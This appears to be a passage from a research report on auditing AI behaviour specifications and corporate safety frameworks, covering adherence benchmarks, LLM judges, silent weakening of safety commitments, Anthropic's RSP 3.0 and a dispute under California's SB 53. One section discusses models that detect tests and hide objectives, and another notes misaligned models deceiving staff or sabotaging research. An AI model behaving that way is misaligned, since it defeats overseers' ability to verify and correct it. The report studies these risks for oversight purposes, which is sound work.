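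Tests of behaviour can miss a conflict like this if every model resolves it the same way. They can also suggest a conflict that isn't there, since models may behave differently because of their training. There are only five confirmed conflicts among the 405 rules, though, so contradictions probably explain just a small part of the failures OpenAI reports.

Both teams chose the Model Spec because it was detailed and public. By publishing rules that outsiders could check, OpenAI let them find its mistakes. They would have had much less to find if the document had only told models to "handle text appropriately". In November 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) observed that Anthropic let the AI balance competing principles itself, and so didn't explicitly specify how to resolve conflicts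 between them. When a rule leaves the decision to the model, an auditor can hardly show that the model broke it.

### How a vague specification earns full marks

Suppose four adults ask a health chatbot how much paracetamol they can take. One version of the chatbot's specification reads, "State the maximum daily dose, and ask whether the user is taking anything else that contains paracetamol." Another reads, "Answer questions about medicines with appropriate care." The table shows the grade that each of four invented answers gets under each rule.

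| User's problem | Chatbot's answer | Specific rule | Vague rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headache | States the maximum and asks about other medicines | Pass | Pass |
| Cold | States the maximum but doesn't ask | Fail | Pass |
| Back pain | Says to follow the packet, and asks about other medicines | Fail | Pass |
| Toothache | States the maximum and asks about other medicines | Pass | Pass |
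| **Score** | | **50%** | **100%** |

The answer about the cold could harm the user, because many cold remedies contain paracetamol and the user might take a double dose. The developer would double its score by switching to the vague rule, without changing any of the chatbot's answers.

In a similar case from the stress test, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. All the answers passed, although Zhang and colleagues considered some much more useful than others.

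A strict judge might decide that "appropriate care" includes asking about other medicines, and fail the answer about the cold. But the judge would then be writing the standard, and another judge might write a different one. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge 5,000 answers against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48% and o3 with 36%. Those two disagreed, for example, about a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods, and Claude failed it because the omissions made it inaccurate. A vague rule therefore makes the result depend more on the choice of judge, though it doesn't guarantee a high score.

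Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, supports publishing adherence results but warns that pressure to score well could lead developers to make rules vague or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. None of these studies tests whether this has happened. OpenAI provides a little evidence against it, having added concrete examples when it expanded the Model Spec's mental health guidance in October 2025, after it had begun publishing adherence results. But the pressure was mild, since SB 53 fines companies for breaking their frameworks and has no equivalent penalty for breaking a behaviour specification.

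### Comparing developers

Anthropic scored highest and Google lowest in SpecEval, but these scores don't reliably rank the companies because each came from a different set of rules, different prompts and a different judge. Chan also points out that Sparrow's rules may no longer apply to Google DeepMind's models, in which case Google lost points for not following rules it no longer used. Outsiders who score company frameworks face a similar problem.

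One remedy is to grade every model against every specification. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, did this with the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. For each rule, they wrote four prompts, ranging from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule, and gave every model the same prompts. All six models with results on both documents did better on the constitution than on the Model Spec.

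| Model | Developer | Points higher on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | 12.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 8.1 |

Models from Meta and Google, which wrote neither document, scored almost 10 points higher on average on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's specification. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported only how its model did on its own rules, Anthropic would have gained roughly that much from having the easier document. After subtracting this average difference, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that any model did better on its own developer's rules. They don't establish why the constitution is easier. Its rules may be vaguer, or they may be closer to what most models already do.

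Comparing models on a single document is more informative. On the Model Spec's strictest rules, GPT-4o failed 36% of the prompts and the two Claude models failed about 19%. GPT-4o is 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test, but the newer GPT-5.5 also did worse than the Claude models. On a subset of the prompts, it failed 32%, compared with their 22% and 23%. The true failure rates may be lower for all the models, because the researchers' method tended to drop qualifications from the rules, making them stricter than the originals.

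Even this method tests only the rules that somebody wrote down. Auditors could instead start with a common set of realistic requests not derived from any one specification. They could then report coverage, the share of requests to which a specification applies, separately from adherence. To measure specificity, they could collect varied answers to each request from many models and count how many the specification rules out. In the paracetamol example, the specific rule excludes two of the four answers and the vague rule excludes none. A developer that made its rules vaguer would then score higher on adherence but visibly lower on specificity.

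Scores for coverage and specificity would not measure whether the rules are any good. A rule that every answer must be a haiku would get nearly full marks on both. Someone, ideally not the developer, still has to judge whether the rules are adequate.

### The developer's own model as judge

SpecEval's main measure has each developer's model grade its own responses, so one objection is that the grades will be too generous. Ahmed and colleagues reply that they intend self-consistency only as a minimum, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgment. If the judge is lenient, a high score is weak evidence that the model follows the rules, but failing even a lenient judge is stronger evidence that it doesn't.

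The available evidence suggests the bias is small. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own answers under their own companies' rules, but that averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave scores close to the self-graded ones. GPT-4.1 was the strictest judge overall and Gemini the most lenient, so leniency can't explain why Google came last. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model as their main judge, then had Google and OpenAI models regrade a sample of the answers. The Claude models' scores moved by less than five points relative to the other models' scores.

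Changing the judge affects absolute scores much more than rankings. In Rhodes and Singer's study, one model's score varied by 22 points across the three judges, but the order of the models barely changed. This is another reason to compare models on the same specification rather than set a pass mark such as 90%.

Using a rival's model as the judge doesn't guarantee better grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts from a test of political even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but never engaged with the request.

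A low score is not always damaging, since the judges may be too literal, as they were in the CPR case. If a model learned a mistaken reading of a rule in training, it could also break the rule and then, as judge, approve its own answer. Adding judges from other companies would help with that, as would having people read a sample of the failures.

### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the constitution's strictest rules in 88 attempts. If those prompts were a random sample of a larger set, an auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate across that set was below about 3%. The auditor would learn little about situations the set didn't include, such as very long conversations.

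The problem is worse if a model can recognize a test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would behave perfectly whenever it might be under test. If an honest model would also pass every test, the auditor's estimate should still be 10% after a thousand passes. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this argument about hidden objectives and deception in general in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a particular capability, or put bounds on its bias, but argue that such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

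Chan adds that a developer is unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviour in its specification. If a company had secretly trained its model to be loyal to the company's owner, the model could follow every published rule and still be dangerous.

Researchers may be able to find some of these properties by looking inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to the model's internals, which independent auditors don't get under current rules.

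## Studies of the wording and revision of AI safety frameworks

Because outsiders can't test a company framework with prompts, most researchers have studied the text. Some score what the frameworks promise at a given time, and others compare old and new versions to see which promises remain. Researchers have found that the frameworks contain few firm promises and that companies have weakened existing promises more often than they have strengthened them, although companies have also added many new ones.

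### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised, at or after the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish one. At least six other companies had made the same promise and not kept it. The 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company finds risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces it, and governs its own decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

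Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, taken from industries with decades of practice. An imaginary company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%. That figure is more telling, because each provision is one that some company has already been willing to publish.

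Comparing typical provisions with the best ones also helps to show whether companies don't know what to promise or are reluctant to promise it. On governance, the median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention internal audits, which are routine in banking, so scientific uncertainty can't explain the omission. On deciding and measuring how much risk is acceptable, even the best provisions together scored only 39%, so the industry may not know what a good promise in this area would look like.

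On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Smaller developers may write ambitious promises more easily because they expect less pressure to act on them, so leading developers might not be able to keep all of these promises if they copied them.

Most of the companies left themselves discretion over one of their most expensive promises, to stop developing a model they couldn't make safe enough. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could leave almost any system running without breaking that promise. Companies were more specific about security, where they could borrow from established practice. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses.

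Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular kind of attack. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would not cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had a comparable model without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

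These clauses have a reasonable purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues warn that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against. Two companies with such clauses could each cite the other as a reason to relax. The clauses therefore differ from the conditional promises that might support deeper commitments, in which each developer accepts a restriction because the others do.

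Stelling and colleagues mostly gave companies credit for having a commitment, not for its quality. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it before causing harm.

### Grading text and grading conduct

A company can also raise its score by promising more than it will do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

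In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded companies' conduct as far as the companies had disclosed it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and awarded a point when a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

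The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of Wang and colleagues' full text gives 22.9%, but that is higher than the individual scores they report would allow.)

Companies' average score of 52% for keeping promises can't be compared directly with their median score of 18% for making them, because Wang and colleagues set a much lower bar, crediting any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies met the watermarking commitment automatically because they didn't make audio or visual models. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company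 broke a commitment, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and publishing details of security measures can help attackers.

The White House commitments were also vague. It was unclear, for instance, what would count as "advancing privacy," so the researchers had to write their own criteria. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

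The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades AI companies on both their written safety frameworks and their conduct. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. One area covers the text of the frameworks, using indicators that SaferAI developed. Another covers the risk assessments that companies have carried out, and a third covers current harms, including results on safety benchmarks, responses to serious incidents and military use. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute can't verify most of what companies report about themselves, so it assumes their official reports are true.

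The experts' views may affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

| Who did the grading | What they graded | How a company could do well without being safer |
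| --- | --- | --- |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of frameworks | Make firm promises and break them |
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct that companies had disclosed | Publish evidence of small steps |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, disclosed conduct and some outside tests | Describe good practices that nobody can verify |

These differences affect the rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's promises were more explicit, but the Index put DeepMind well ahead. In the Index, a company's grade for its framework is usually close to its grade for current harms. Meta, however, got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has published no framework, got a C- for current harms.

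### How the promises have changed

The Index's reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels. Finding out how common such changes are requires comparing the frameworks line by line.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined 710 commitments in 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. For each commitment in an old version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the new one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what a result obliged the company to do. Zhu then recorded whether the company had strengthened the commitment, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also listed any new commitments. If a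 change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Next, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn about the change. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced:** Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if mitigations bring the risk down far enough, and its changelog describes the change.
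- **Partly announced:** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not in which direction.
- **Silent:** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation remains, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

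Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 118 were silent and another 134 were only partly announced. The "silent revision rate" is 30% on a lenient reading, which counts only the silent changes, and 64% on a strict one, which counts both. The strict rate is more relevant to a journalist who relies on the changelog, and the lenient rate to an auditor who has time to compare the documents and needs only a hint about where to look.

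xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Some companies also replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models that its framework covered, so a model that only matched the most capable existing ones was no longer included. Anyone who had downloaded version 1.1 earlier that month would have had a different version 1.1.

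The table lists the 12 revisions by date. Its third column includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere, and its last column uses the strict reading.

| New version | Existing commitments changed | Number weakened | New commitments | Changes not fully announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | 57 | 47 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI second draft (February 2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No account |
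| OpenAI 2 (2025) | 32 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI (August 2025) | 27 | 17 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | 23 | 17 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI (December 2025) | 4 | 1 | 5 | No account |
| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | 60 | 56 | 26 | 67% |
| Microsoft (2026) | 13 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Meta 2 (2026) | 24 | 11 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | 16 | 6 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2.0 (2026) | 15 | 11 | 9 | 71% |
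| xAI (June 2026) | 34 | 24 | 10 | No account |
| **Total** | **306** | **230** | **173** | **64%** |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it 75% of the time. If the 173 new commitments also count as changes, about 48% of all changes weakened a commitment. Meta added a third of the new commitments in a single revision, and without Meta the share that weakened a commitment rises to 55%. So it would be misleading to say either that three-quarters of all changes weakened commitments or that the new commitments made up for the weakening.

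Counting commitments can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because each commitment counts equally. Microsoft's longer interval between discussions and Anthropic's removal of a promise to pause training each add one to the total. New commitments also vary in value. Zhu warns that the number for Naver is too high because only an English summary of the company's 2024 version is still public.

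Companies were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about equally likely to mention the general area of either kind of change, but less likely to make the change clear when they had weakened a promise.

For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to apply when AI sped up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and changed the comparison to "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't infer an intention to mislead from cases like this, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they added.

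### Before and after California's law

The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, from 78% (113 of 144) to 72% (117 of 162). It should have risen if the threat of fines makes companies weaken their promises. The strict rate of silence rose from 60% to 67%.

Neither change is strong evidence about the law's effect, because there were only six revisions on each side of the date and the mix of companies differed. OpenAI appears only before the date, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only after it. Among the three companies that revised their frameworks in both periods, the share of weakenings rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI, but fell from 74% to 38% at Google DeepMind.

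The date SB 53 took effect also doesn't cleanly separate frameworks written before the law from those written in response to it. Companies had three months to prepare after Newsom signed it, and xAI published a new version of its framework two days before it took effect. The European Code came out in the same period. Zhu's data also lack a comparison group of similar companies that don't face fines.

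### How reliable the counts are

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a Claude model code the documents first, and then settled disputed cases alone. No other person coded the changes independently. As a check, Zhu had the same model repeat the coding three times and gave 50 cases to two other Claude models.

All the models' codes largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but matched less closely on whether the company had announced a change. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a change was announced, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced".

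The lenient silence rate depends heavily on such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 77% to 75%. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore much more secure than any particular figure for silence.

The gap between 70% and 52% is also less certain than it looks. A standard test suggests that chance alone would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time, but the test treats each change as independent, and many of the changes came from the same few revisions. There were also only 54 strengthenings to compare. Still, the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account.

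All the coding models came from Anthropic, one of the companies whose frameworks they coded. Any leniency towards their own developer isn't obvious from the results, since Anthropic's latest major revision has one of the highest shares of weakenings in the data.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

That revision produced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Earlier versions had defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this as implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time.

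Anthropic dropped that commitment. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also loosened several promises about future models:

- Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to it alone.
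- Anthropic had promised to make an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the nearest equivalent to the affirmative case is another industry recommendation.
- Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities, and now specifies them for one.

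Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain its protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks, and explain why the company decided to continue. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

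Anthropic's promise to pause, since dropped, was always less firm than it sounded. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, required only that a competitor be about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Zhu found that in this version Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention this change.

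Anthropic was more open in 2026. It explained at length why it was ending the pause commitment, but its account of about 14,000 words omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For the next revision, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. The redline showed all five material changes that Zhu found in that revision, four of which weakened the policy. Zhu proposes making companies list every material change. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force by July 8.

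### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

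The company also argued that burdensome requirements attached to a threshold discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed it. If the evidence about a new model is ambiguous, and calling it dangerous means stopping work for a year, staff will be tempted to give the reassuring evidence more weight. A strict promise about what to do at a threshold can therefore make the company less honest about whether a model has reached it.

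Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave more detail in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from government-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting their use so much that the effect would be similar. He thought neither would be a good idea for Anthropic if its competitors didn't do the same.

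He also argued that evidence about risk was less clear than the designers of these policies had expected. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused alone while the evidence was this unclear would seem to be raising a false alarm.

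Karnofsky doesn't think the old policy failed. He believes it made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been, because the commitment forced many teams to cooperate on something that wasn't their priority. This is some evidence that a standard that a company writes for itself can change what it does, although it comes from someone who helped to design the approach. Public goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking a promise may achieve less if the old commitments worked because they were demanding.

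### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and actually pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They prefer the third because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep.

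Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports, because models can be dangerous before a company releases them, and no other company explains its decisions to continue in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a report is required only in narrow circumstances. A report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high would also attract much less attention than a pause, so they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

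They suggest several promises that Anthropic could have made with little disadvantage, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. These promises would be checkable and wouldn't require Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Competition therefore better explains why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment than why it replaced it with so few firm promises.

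They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weakening without the new transparency. The Index shows that other companies have also weakened their frameworks, but some did so before February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and DeepMind's 2025 version let it take competitors into account. Anthropic was at least partly following a trend, though its own 2024 escape clause may have contributed to that trend.

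### Comparing the revisions with the predictions

A company that weakens its framework strategically can be expected to replace specific promises with vaguer ones, and several companies have made changes of this kind. DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its framework. Anthropic used to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, but replaced that trigger with regular reports. xAI had promised to deploy only models that were dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, and now promises that risks will be "acceptable".

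But a specific promise can still be a weak one. A model could have lied 49% of the time on MASK and still met xAI's old standard. Removing that threshold makes xAI's compliance harder to check but doesn't necessarily make its models less safe. Zhu didn't code how easy each promise was to check, so nobody knows whether companies removed checkable promises more often than other promises.

xAI's revision also has the most suspicious timing. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. This is what one would expect from a company avoiding a breach. xAI may instead have found the tests uninformative, but it published no explanation that would let outsiders tell which was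 the reason.

Companies strengthened some promises and added new ones, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only trying to reduce their exposure. DeepMind strengthened most of the commitments it changed in version 3.1, and Meta added 57 new ones. Companies probably made some of these additions to meet legal requirements, because California and the European Code both specify subjects that a framework must cover. That would explain why companies add text on new subjects while loosening older promises that no law required them to make.

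In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed the promises it was most likely to break, and did so before they came due, which closely fits one prediction. Legal penalties explain the change poorly, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, and a $1 million fine is trivial next to the cost of stopping development for years. According to Anthropic, the problem was the cost of keeping its promises while competitors made no similar sacrifice. A larger fine would not have solved that problem and might have led Anthropic to drop the promises sooner.

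## Disputes under California's frontier AI law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group made further accusations in September. As of early December, neither the attorney general nor any court appears to have announced a penalty or ruling under the law, so nobody knows yet how a judge would interpret a company's framework.

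A single case can show that a problem is possible and how it came about, but not how common it is. These cases are also an unusual sample, because a company with vague promises, like Developer B, would be hard to accuse of breaking them. The fact that both sets of accusations concern OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that it breaks more promises than its competitors.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

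On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it could remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI explained in the report accompanying the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

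The rating triggered several requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A table in that document lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protection "against misalignment" whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The safeguards column lists no further condition for this requirement.

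In the risks column, however, OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, relied on the safeguards column. It argued that the model needed misalignment safeguards because OpenAI had rated it High, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it. OpenAI had already admitted in a note added to the system card that the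 framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

OpenAI hardly disputed that the safeguards were missing. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. So the dispute was mostly about whether the requirement applied.

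OpenAI's reading has reasonable support. The autonomy condition is in the same row as the safeguard, and it makes sense to require a safeguard only when the risk it addresses is present. OpenAI also published its interpretation with the model, before the accusation became public. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier summary by ailabwatch, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for High cybersecurity capability, so at least one careful reader was unsure about this requirement before anyone had a stake in the answer.

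Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's position. A second table deals with long-range autonomy itself, and requires a misalignment safeguards report for autonomous models that have High capability in any area OpenAI tracks. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat this rule. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the documents weren't ambiguous at all.

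OpenAI's framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that a Safeguards Report can make. The company could have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it by arguing that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. It would then have had to write down its evidence, the remaining risk and any important limitations. Instead, it treated autonomy as a condition of the requirement and so avoided having to produce the report.

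### How the ambiguity worked as a defence

OpenAI's defence also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust test for. The company relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

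The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability, although it wasn't sure, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it had no reliable way to determine. If it had been equally cautious about both, the misalignment safeguards would have been mandatory even on its own reading. At launch, OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users were ready, but its safeguards against misalignment were unfinished. That may have made caution about autonomy harder, although it doesn't prove that the difficulty influenced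 the decision.

An invented example shows how much the wording could matter in court. Suppose the safeguards were missing, a judge is equally likely to accept either reading, and the state has a 10% chance of proving, without an accepted test, that the model is autonomous. With the ambiguous wording, the state has a 55% chance of winning. There is a 50% chance that the judge accepts the Midas Project's reading, and a 5% chance (50% × 10%) that the judge accepts OpenAI's reading but finds the model autonomous.

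| Wording of the promise | State's chance of proving a breach |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards required for every High model | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 55% |
| Safeguards required only for High models with long-range autonomy | 10% |

Ambiguity cuts the state's chances of enforcement almost in half. The clarification OpenAI promised would make the wording easier to understand, but it would cut those chances much further unless OpenAI also committed to a test for autonomy.

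OpenAI probably didn't choose the ambiguous wording to avoid a fine. It published this version of the framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. But it could have fixed the wording before releasing the model, and the Midas Project argued that it should have. Calvin made a similar criticism. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies rewrite their own plans.

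Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly. But courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, so OpenAI might still have won. State guidance could prevent some of these disputes, for example by telling companies to put every condition on a safeguard next to the safeguard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

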